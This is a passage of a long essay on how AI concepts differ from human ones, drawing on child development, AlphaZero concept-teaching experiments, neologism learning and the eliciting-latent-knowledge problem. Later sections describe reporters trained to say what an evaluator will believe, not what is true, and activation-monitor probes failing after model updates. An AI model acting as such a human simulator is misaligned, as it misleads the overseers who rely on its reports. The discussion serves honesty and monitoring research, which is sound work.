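She answered that children attach the words they hear to concepts they already have. A preschooler who hears that grandfather is dead doesn't yet think of the body as a machine that can break down. The child instead attaches "dead" to the nearest idea available, which is that grandfather is gone and can't do anything. The child then uses the word correctly most of the time, and adults don't notice the misunderstanding.

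This shows that learning from human language doesn't guarantee human concepts. It's less clear whether it gives a reason to expect a language model's concepts to differ from human ones, because Carey's explanation depends on learners having concepts before they learn the words. A language model starts with random numbers, so early in training it has no concepts for a word to attach to wrongly. Later it does, since a network that has learned broad distinctions first has to fit new words to them, but those distinctions also came from human text.

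Some systems that combine text and pictures come closer to having prior concepts, though the order is reversed. Rane and colleagues describe an image generator that takes a trained language model, leaves it unchanged and learns which pictures go with its words, so the pictures have to fit categories that already exist. They compare this to a later theory of Carey's, in which children first learn some words as placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning.

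The Othello networks suggest another source of mismatch, which has no close parallel in Carey's argument. They learned from correct records of play but still merged positions, apparently because their task never required them to distinguish two positions with the same legal moves. A language model is trained to predict what people write next, so its training does little to make it distinguish things that lead people to write the same words, such as a diamond and a perfect glass copy that nobody has detected.

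In another respect, a language model is better placed than a four-year-old. Dosher's son had probably never heard anyone talk about young worms. A model trained on biology textbooks has processed thousands of sentences about larvae, eggs and offspring, as well as arguments about whether viruses are alive. For words that people discuss at length, text includes the unusual cases that expose a different concept, but it includes fewer of them for things that people rarely discuss or have never seen. A program such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had no human vocabulary to correct its concepts.

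### Bodies, starting points and borrowed ontologies

A child and an adult have different concepts but share much else, including the same kind of body and senses. Carey and many other psychologists also think that infants start with some concepts in common, such as those of objects and of beings that act. Kuhn's local incommensurability depends on this kind of common ground. Rane and colleagues point out that two friends can talk about apples even if one imagines a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one, because both have held and eaten apples. They therefore think we should demand stronger proof of shared meaning from an AI system.

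Koepke and colleagues make a similar point using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal can perceive. For example, a tick perceives differences in temperature and a bat perceives echoes. If a language model's *Umwelt* is text, all of its concepts might differ from ours, which would be a greater difference than any in the history of science.

Their own results make that unlikely for ordinary objects. A model trained only on text sorts captions into much the same broad categories that a model trained only on pictures uses for the matching pictures. The people who wrote the text had bodies and described what they saw and touched, so the text model learns much of this shared structure from their descriptions. Some of the finer arrangement is still missing, even with captions several paragraphs long.

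A language model has also encountered more ontologies than any child has. Its training text may include Priestley and Lavoisier, Aristotle and Newton, bedtime stories and nursing manuals. A person who grows up with one theory of burning has to give it up to adopt another, but a model can probably continue a text based on either theory, because its training rewards doing so. It may be more like a historian who has learned to speak as a phlogiston chemist than like the chemist, and a historian can supply the gloss that Kuhn thought translation needed.

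If a model can explain one human ontology in terms of another, it already does part of a translator's job. But someone who asks it whether a gas is "pure air" has to know which ontology it is using to answer, and a small change in wording might change which one it uses. The model may also make its own predictions with a different ontology from the one it uses in conversation. For example, it could explain every human theory of heat and still predict a reactor's temperature from variables that appear in none of them.

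The comparisons of categories don't test this, because they assign each model one arrangement of the items. Researchers could test it by placing the same statement about a heated metal within a text from 1780 and within a modern one, then checking whether the model's internal groups change. If "calx" moves from the elements to the compounds, the model has at least two arrangements, and a single comparison with human categories has averaged them or used one by accident.

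### Would translation fail in the same places?

The networks in these studies contain coarser categories, finer groups that cut across each other, and what look like fragments. None of these is a convincing case of strong differentiation or of a whole group of terms that depend on one another, the changes that caused translators the most trouble. Such cases may be rare in networks, or the tests may have missed them. Few of the tests could have found one, because they compare which things a system groups together and seldom follow its reasoning from one step to the next.

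Even if a network did have a concept like the child's "heavy", its translator would have an advantage over psychologists. The child's answer depends on context, and nobody can return her to the same state to try another block. Researchers who have a copy of a network can reset it as often as they like and change one word of the input at a time. They can learn how its answers depend on context far more completely than Smith and colleagues could with 78 children. They still can't check every possible context, and the theorem about natural latents doesn't cover the unchecked ones when the network predicts better than its translators.

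Repetition doesn't make an argument translatable, though. The child's reasoning about the balance was valid in her terms but invalid in an adult's, even with every answer correctly translated. To look for this in a network, researchers could adapt the test with the blocks. They would need two quantities that people distinguish but that usually rise and fall together in the training data, and cases where the two conflict. If the network's answers followed one quantity in some contexts and the other elsewhere, and it reasoned as though all those answers were about the same thing, it would be much like the five-year-old with the aluminium block.

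## Learning a machine's concepts instead of translating them

A historian can learn phlogiston chemistry even though nobody can fully translate it. A child who separates weight from density does something harder, since she starts with the single concept "heavy" and ends up with two that it couldn't express. If people can do this, they may also be able to learn an AI system's concepts where translation fails.

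Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Learners first pick up a group of new words and the relations between them. At this stage the words mean little apart from those relations, and Carey calls the group a placeholder structure. Learners then fill it in by connecting it to things they already understand, using analogies, extreme cases and guesses that they check against further examples.

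Her most detailed example is counting. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), a reply to critics of her book *The Origin of Concepts*, Carey says that children use number words for about a year and a half before they work out how the words represent number. A child who understands "one" may spend six to nine months using "two" for any group of more than one before it comes to mean exactly two. The memorised list of number words is the placeholder. Children learn the first three or four words by matching them to small groups that they can hold in memory. Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the group, and they extend this to "five", "six" and "seven", which lets them express "exactly seven" for the first time.

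Physics students go through something similar. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, quote the philosopher Ned Block on his first physics course. He learned how "energy", "momentum" and "mass" were related and how to calculate the right values, without anyone defining the terms in words he already knew. Someone who knows only that force equals mass times acceleration can tell that the same force accelerates a larger mass less. A student who thought mass was the space an object takes up will have to revise that idea to fit the equation. Carey doesn't count Block's course as a real case of bootstrapping, but it illustrates the first stage well.

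Sometimes nobody has the new concept yet, so nobody can supply the words. Carey's example is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who borrowed the mathematics of forces in a fluid as a placeholder for modeling electricity and magnetism.

### Rice, dots and density

Carey describes a lesson for older primary-school children who don't yet distinguish weight from density. The teacher asks them to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, half a grain, half of that, and so on. Most of them agree that eventually the rice weighs 0 grams. The teacher then asks how a pile that weighs 2 grams can consist of pieces that weigh 0 grams. No number of zeros adds up to two, so the children have a reason to stop thinking that a tiny piece weighs nothing, a belief that makes density hard to grasp.

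The other lesson uses pictures of boxes with dots in them. The number of boxes stands for volume, the total number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. For example, a picture of three boxes with four dots each and a picture of six boxes with two dots each both contain 12 dots, but the first has more dots per box. Adding three more boxes of four dots to the first picture doubles the total number of dots but not the number per box, just as adding an identical steel block doubles the weight but not the density. A child can see both weight and density in the picture, which she can't do with a block in her hand.

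Carey cites a 1997 study by Smith, Maclin, Grosslight and Davis as evidence that such lessons work. It compared a curriculum built on these techniques with a closely matched one that left them out. TERC's special teaching gives an idea of how much lessons can achieve. It roughly doubled the share of children who could consistently tell heavier objects from heavier materials, though many still couldn't by the end of fifth grade. We also can't tell from test scores whether a child went from the words to the picture to the concept, as Carey's account requires.

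### Could the child have said it all along?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a radically new concept. Clatterbuck and Gentry set out his argument in steps, which come down to these:

1. Learning a concept means confirming a hypothesis about what it means.
2. To confirm a hypothesis, a learner has to be able to think it.
3. A learner who can't define the new concept with the concepts she already has can't think that hypothesis.
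4. She can therefore learn only those concepts that she could already define.

If Fodor was right, a child who learns what density is could already have expressed the concept before learning it. He also thought that most everyday concepts have no definitions. This led him to the notorious conclusion that concepts such as doorknob and electron are either innate or acquired in some way other than learning.

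The psychologists Rips and Hespos made a related objection to Carey's book. They argued that if bootstrapping leads from the old concepts to the new ones, there must be a function from one set to the other, and so a translation. Carey replied that translating means expressing a statement in a language one already has, as when an English speaker turns "Je suis heureux" into "I am happy", whereas bootstrapping builds a second language. She seems to be right, because a course of lessons that taught every six-year-old to understand density still wouldn't be a definition of density in a six-year-old's terms.

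Her reply doesn't explain how a learner builds a new concept. The philosopher Georges Rey objects to the use of analogy. To see that density is like dots per box, a child has to see that each is one amount divided by another. If she already has that idea, Rey argues, she has nothing left to learn.

Clatterbuck and Gentry try to answer this kind of objection, starting from Quine's suggestion that people are born with a sense of which things are similar. A child who hears a banana called "yellow" can extend the word to similar colours without already having a concept of what all yellow things share. But if her sense of similarity never changed, she could learn only concepts that fit it, and Fodor's problem would return. Clatterbuck and Gentry therefore argue that learning can change which features people use to compare things. They take their models of such learning from data analysis and machine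 learning.

For example, someone who compares the steel and aluminium blocks by weight and volume will find the small steel block most like the small aluminium one. If she also starts comparing weight for a given volume, she will group the small steel block with the large steel one. She doesn't need to define this feature before it affects which blocks seem alike to her.

The changes a learner can undergo are probably limited from the start, as a follower of Fodor could reply. But even if she is able to acquire a concept, she can't think with it until she has acquired it.

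### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Children learn about density from teachers who already understand it, but lessons on a concept that only a machine has would have to come from the machine itself. Researchers have tried this with the chess program AlphaZero. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

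AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it had rated as worse. At each step t, the network's activity is a list of numbers, written z⁺ₜ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for a worse one. They looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where v · z is the sum of the numbers in z, each multiplied by its weight. Many lists of weights might meet this condition, so they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. Such a list represents something that the preferred plan increases, for instance how active a player's pieces are. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

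This gave them many candidate concepts, some of which applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on less than 20% of the positions that exemplified a concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

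To find out which of the remaining concepts were new, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than from its activity on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test is indirect because it depends on which positions came up in human games, not on what the players were thinking. An idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to use could therefore pass as new.

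Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without a name or an explanation for any concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
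| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With these results, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than chance, but less certain than reported.

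The experiment also had no human control group. The researchers compared their pupil networks with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may have improved partly because the first puzzles taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for unobvious moves.

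In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

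This concept is hard to define. Schut and colleagues write that it seems to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, and they concede that readers may not see exactly what its examples have in common. Grandmasters already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they were surprised by how AlphaZero combined such ideas and where it applied them. The 2023 version suggests that human players overlook some plans because they rely on general principles, such as keeping the king safe.

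This looks more like what research on children calls enrichment than like a child learning to separate weight from density. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people can learn, from examples alone, something a network represents and nobody has a word for, but it is much weaker evidence that they could learn a concept their existing concepts can't express.

### New words for machine concepts

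Schut and colleagues didn't need words for their concepts because they could rely on the grandmasters to generalise from examples. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and AI systems will need new words, or neologisms, to communicate. A new word lets people refer to a complicated concept briefly and combine it with words they already know.

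A new word can also keep people from mistaking a machine's concept for a human one. Researchers found a neuron whose activity corresponded fairly well to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume the neuron represents what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

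"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" considers the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new idea at greater length. It accepts that this may be possible but points out how clumsy it would be. People could manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form words such as "houseboat". That is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't support the title's claim that we can't understand AI without them. Kuhn's work suggests a better argument. Some terms make sense only together, so a long description of one would need the others too.

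In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried teaching new words to the language model Gemma-3-4B-IT, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They took 700 questions, added a request for the kind of answer named by a new word, and paired them with answers that had a certain property, such as being one sentence long. They then trained only the new word's numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the word made the model give such answers.

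They then measured, on 100 other questions, how much of the difference between the model's ordinary answers and the training answers the word reproduced:

(score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score).

The average for seven properties was 92%, although the word for long answers reached only 36%.

The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. The training data contained no definitions, but some of the answers were apt. For instance, the model defined the word for wrong answers as responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check the explanations, the researchers had a stronger model summarise the replies to twelve questions about each word, then put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. The summaries reproduced 83% of the difference on average.

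Single-word synonyms did worse, averaging 39% even with the best one for each property, and some were baffling. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, the model's list included "lack". When they then asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

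This check measures an explanation's effect on a model, so "lack" does well even though a person learns nothing from it. An explanation can also do well for the wrong reason. The summary for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words, misspellings and refusals. It scored 127%, meaning it produced answers even more wrong than those in the training data. A random word is a wrong answer to most questions, but nobody would explain "wrong" that way.

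People had also chosen most of the seven properties, such as flattery, and could already name them. A separate experiment came closest to a machine's own concept, using a new word for answers to which a Gemini model gives a higher probability. Using the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. They didn't test whether people could learn to recognise these answers.

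Giving a model a new word it has not been trained on may worsen its performance. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved average machine translation performance.

### How to tell that someone has learned the concept

Chess made it easy to test whether the grandmasters had learned AlphaZero's concepts, because Schut and colleagues could compare each answer with AlphaZero's move. Anyone who doubts that move can play the position out and see who wins, which tests whether the concept is any good.

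For many questions about the world, people can make only the first comparison. Suppose a guard at the diamond vault spends months studying the predictor's variable for a certain glitter, until she can predict its value. She has then learned the machine's concept, at least for cases like those she has practised on. She still can't tell whether the concept distinguishes diamonds from perfect glass copies, because nobody can check. Even her agreement with the machine may not extend to cases she hasn't tried, just as Barbara Dosher and her son agreed about which animals have babies until she asked about worms.

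Mathematics also has an objective test, and AI systems have recently given mathematicians a lot to learn. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods do. Computer scientists take this to mean that no fast method for finding them exists. The release included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

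The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for years. Her husband, Aaronson, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she told him the AI's proof felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that much of it was unclear or made no sense. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs and that the race to understand them had just started.

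The computer's check shows that the theorem is true, but not that anyone has learned the idea behind it. Hadari and Koberda say this of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Once the people who maintain Lean had certified it, mathematicians could publicly explain why they accepted the theorem. They still had to find out why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Abouzaid making a similar remark about another AI-assisted proof by Levent Alpöge. He said the formal version was making people confident that the statement was correct, but the effort to digest the proof had "just begun".

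A mathematician who has learned the idea behind a proof should be able to use it, for example to prove a different theorem or find a shorter proof of the same one. A computer can check that work too, so mathematics also has an objective test of learning, though a harder one than solving a chess puzzle. According to Hadari and Koberda, mathematicians responded to OpenAI's release with seminars, their own explanations and attempts to generalise the results. Of these, the generalisations are the most useful for testing learning, because someone can give a seminar that follows a proof line by line without grasping the idea.

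These proofs differ from Priestley's chemistry because Lean defines every new object in terms of earlier ones. Existing mathematical language could therefore express everything in the Unique Games proof from the start. That met Fodor's condition for learning a concept, but Moshkovitz still found the proof bewildering. So even an exact translation of a machine's idea may leave people with most of the work of understanding it.

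People may be unable to learn some of a machine's concepts. Hadari and Koberda suggest that some ways of organising concepts could be beyond a community's capacities, however long it keeps trying. The chess experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human players, because Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters only concepts that an earlier version of the network could learn.

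## Training an AI system to answer honestly when concepts differ

People may never learn some of a machine's concepts, and they won't always have time to learn the others. They could instead train the system to translate its answers into human concepts. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the reporter is meant to do this by using the predictor's internal state to answer questions.

### Two reporters with the same answers

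Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. They suppose the predictor and the people each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on some of the others. The two nets may contain quite different variables.

One reporter, the direct translator, uses the predictor's variables to work out what values the human variables should have, and answers from those values. If the predictor's variables indicate a theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, even if the picture looks fine.

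The other is the human simulator, which uses only the planned actions and the video. It predicts what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a screen in front of the camera would fool a person, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

Training a reporter on cases that people can check, such as clumsy thefts that anyone would notice, gives an honest reporter no advantage over a human simulator. People reach the right conclusion in these cases, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. The two differ only in cases where people can't tell what happened, and nobody can supply the right answers for those. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

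Christiano and colleagues looked for training cases that would separate the two. A trustworthy person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers and then label the result, since she knows what she did. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer, who thinks of every trick a person could except those that depend on physics unknown to people. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow.

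People might therefore adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos and use it to label cases. The main obstacle is then a mismatch of concepts. The best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people using it could label only the pictures. Or it may have a variable called "diamond" that now stands for something else, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

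Another idea is to prefer simple reporters, but this would favor the human simulator over the direct translator if the predictor's concepts were different enough from ours. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. That dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. For example, if the predictor models a room as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, molecules, solid bodies and finally the number of people in the room. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how people think.

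Christiano and colleagues thought that a mismatch in fundamental physics would be relatively easy to translate. They were very unsure how important messier mismatches are. They wrote that finding the correspondence between the two models could be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

Correct labels can teach a model the wrong thing even without a human simulator. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes of the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them backwards. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages, where they followed a probe that Laubrock had fitted only to news texts. The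 training seems to have attached the label "AI" to a difference between human and AI writing that holds in news but is reversed in chats.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the human simulator by telling a model how good its evaluator was. The model had to say whether a proposed answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward often favoured agreeing with wrong answers, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a description it had never seen in training. It then approved about 22% of the wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs failed.

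The method also had an easy test, because people and the model share the concept of a correct sum. If their concepts differed, "a perfect evaluator" could mean either someone who knows all the facts but still thinks in human concepts, or someone who has adopted better ones.

### A theorem about feedback on answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. These are networks with arrows from causes to effects. They include the agent's decision, which here is its answer, and its reward. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe.

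In the main example, an AI system receives weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and somebody asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it. It is a latent variable for them, so the reward can't depend on it directly.

One diagram describes how the world works and another describes how the agent believes it works. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

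P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every value ŷ,

where P is the agent's own probability and o is what it has observed. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman and repeats a rare mistaken call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules their correct report.

For a capable enough agent with enough information, Friedl and colleagues prove that the best guess is always right, so honest answers and truthful ones are the same. This suggests that developers should reward true answers. But somebody has to judge which answers are true, and two further results show how that can go wrong:

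- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that makes the best possible use of the reward is dishonest. It says what the evaluator will believe.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. This holds for any training method that has no preference among equally capable agents.

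The agent in both results is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or incorrect without making a mistake. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct then behaves exactly like one that predicts the engineer's label, until some code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

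The result about perfect feedback is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The proof constructs one agent that earns full reward in training and answers dishonestly afterwards. A training method that doesn't favour some capable agents over others might produce this agent, but the proof doesn't show how likely that is. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that favour some agents over others that behave identically in training, for example because of their internal workings.

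Friedl and colleagues assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that each question unambiguously names one of those variables. Their theorem therefore applies to parties who already share every concept. They say they have set aside the problem of differing ontologies.

### Questions that pick out no variable, or two

The definition of honesty applies only when the variables are shared. If Y is missing from the agent's model, the agent has no probability for it and so no best guess to report. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in that case, but leave the question open.

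Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to apply a function that computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. They admit that they can't specify this function in general or say why one should exist. Their intuition is that the human's model and the predictor's both predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's variable to the real thing and from there to the human variable. This suits "dephlogisticated air", because Priestley had some of that gas, oxygen, in a flask, but it doesn't help with "phlogiston", because no such substance exists.

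The reporter also has to find the right variables to translate. *Two challenges for ELK* points out that it is hard to distinguish a system's beliefs from its other representations. For instance, to predict what a guard will do, the predictor may represent the diamond as on its pedestal because the guard thinks it is there.

Even when the function exists, a reporter can apply it at the wrong step. Suppose two thieves have left the vault, and the predictor gives the diamond a 40% chance of being on its pedestal, a 30% chance of being in one thief's bag and a 30% chance of being in the other's. A reporter that picks the most probable place, the pedestal, and then translates it will say that the diamond is in the vault, but there is a 60% chance that it isn't. The owner asked about the vault, so the honest answer is "no", and the reporter reaches it only by translating all the probabilities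 before it guesses.

Hartry Field's treatment of Newton's "mass" suggests a rule for when two variables fit the question equally well. The system can honestly answer "yes" if it would say yes about both variables, and "no" if it would say no about both. Otherwise, neither word alone is an honest answer.

Some human concepts also make the direct translator harder to distinguish from the human simulator. An adult has to know what a child is comparing a block with to apply the child's "heavy" correctly, so a direct translator for that child would need a partial model of the child. A reporter can model how people classify things and still be honest, as long as it applies their concepts to everything the predictor has worked out, whereas the human simulator applies them only to what people can see.

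Honesty could also be defined as giving the answer the asker would give, in her own concepts, if she knew everything relevant that the system knows. This definition works for most ordinary questions, but it fails when learning those facts would change her concepts. For example, a six-year-old who learned all about density would no longer call a block "heavier stuff" in her old sense.

### "Is the diamond safe?"

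If the owner of the vault asks the system whether her diamond is safe, the honest answer depends on how the system's concepts differ from hers.

If she and the system differ only in their beliefs, the system can simply correct her. For example, a dealer may have sold her a piece of glass as a diamond years ago. She has the concepts of glass and diamond, so the system can tell her that there never was a diamond.

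The system may have finer categories than she does, such as a variable for every point in the vault or for two hundred degrees of scratching. It can then translate directly into her categories and answer "yes" or "no", leaving out detail she didn't ask for.

The system might also treat safety as a relation between the stone, a threat and a period of time. The owner leaves out the threat and the period, much as people give a weight without the location. The system can usually assume that she means burglars and the near future. If the vault will stop every burglar but not Thursday's flood, the system should tell her about the flood.

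The diamond owner's concept may be the undifferentiated one. Christiano and colleagues mention a robbery in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years. By "the diamond", the owner means both a particular piece of matter and a particular crystal. She has never had to separate them, because an ordinary stone keeps the same atoms. The AI system may track each separately. After this robbery, the crystal is still in the vault but the original matter is gone.

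"Yes" is the right answer if she wants to wear the stone or sell it, but it may be wrong if she values the stone because her great-grandmother wore it. The system could guess which she cares about, but if it guessed wrong, she wouldn't find out. It should therefore explain that the stone looks and behaves as before but that someone has replaced all the carbon in it, so that she can decide whether that counts as a theft.

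Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which somebody replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute. They accept that it may be unclear whether it's still the same chair, but think it would be plainly false to say nothing had happened to it. The gloss likewise only has to rule out the ordinary explanation of why the stone looks unchanged, and doesn't have to settle what counts as the same diamond.

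Cross-cutting categories are worse. Suppose the system sorts stones by their cut, putting round-cut diamonds with round-cut glass and square-cut diamonds with square-cut glass. It then can't infer a stone's material from its group, just as you can't infer which metal one of the four blocks is made of from its size. The owner will still take a "yes" from the system to mean that it has ruled out a glass copy, and a "no" to mean that the diamond has gone.

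"I don't know" also misleads her, even though it sounds more honest. She might conclude that the system understands the difference but lacks evidence, and install a better camera. That won't help if the system ignores the material whatever the picture shows. The system should reject the question and tell her what it does track, which is that a stone with the same cut as hers is on the pedestal.

An AI system can account for differences between its categories and human ones only if it can compare them. Otherwise it will say "yes" in good faith, just as Barbara Dosher's son said that pigeons have babies. Someone would have to ask it about an object they know is a glass copy to discover the difference.

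Sometimes a question uses a concept that has no counterpart in the system's model. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to what any individual wants. If the owner of a diamond asks whether the guard wants to steal it, the system has no variable for the guard's wishes, though it may still predict well what the guard will say and do. It should reject the question and answer a related one, for instance by saying that it expects the guard to leave with the diamond on Friday night. The owner can act on that answer, but to understand why the system predicts this, she would have to learn its sociology, as a historian learns phlogiston chemistry.

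If a system can reject questions and people reward rejections that sound reasonable, it may learn to produce plausible excuses whenever a question is awkward. Glosses have the same weakness, because an evaluator who can't check whether the diamond is there can't check a longer answer about it either.

### When a working translator breaks

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo asks whether an AI system might suddenly develop new concepts and break a previously working translator. Del Rivo distinguishes two kinds of change. In an ontic shift, the system starts or stops believing in a particular thing, such as a dog called Fido. In an ontological shift, it gives up a whole class of things, such as dogs, or radically changes its idea of what they are.

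A translator can report an ontic shift like any other new belief, but an ontological shift may remove the variables the translator reads. Del Rivo's example is a system whose safety depends on its concept of a human being, and which then stops believing that human beings exist. Developers could try to keep the system's concepts from changing, but this might limit what it can learn.

Del Rivo doesn't estimate how likely such a shift is. Translators often break just because further training changes how a network encodes a concept it still has. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two language models to detect things like harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without changing the probes. After fine-tuning, AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) fell by at least 0.05 in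 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. When the update only stored the model's numbers less precisely, this happened in at most about 3% of cases.

New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the distinctions had usually survived. In a repair test, Duan also fixed all 111 failures without new labels by realigning the new model's internal activity with the old model's.

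Longer training can do more damage to probes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the network's internal space made up for about half of the change, and the rest needed a more complicated adjustment. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered only about half the loss, and the experiment can't show how much of the rest was due to the model no longer having the information.

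Some probes last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to forecast a model's benchmark performance. A probe from step 400,000 of training still had an AUC of about 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Another type in the study dropped from 0.67 to 0.56, so durability depends on the probe as well as the model.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) comes closer to showing a change in the concepts themselves. During training, features that at first responded to particular words or parts of words came to respond to whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so someone tracking only accuracy would have missed it. But features gradually becoming more general is a much less drastic change than a system suddenly having no category for people.

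Developers can fix ordinary breakage by realigning or refitting a translator after every update, but this wouldn't be enough after a real conceptual change. Realignment without labels works only if the old distinctions still exist in a new form. If the system had replaced its single concept of a diamond with separate concepts for the matter and the crystal, realignment might produce a mixture of the two that gave the right answer for every ordinary stone. Only a labelled case in which one concept applies and the other doesn't would reveal the error.

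Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is somewhat reassuring if we treat the system before and after training as two agents. Where the two versions make the same predictions, any old concept that meets the theorem's conditions can be computed from the new ones. But someone would still have to rebuild the translator, and training usually aims to change a system's predictions.

### Do safety questions use shared concepts?

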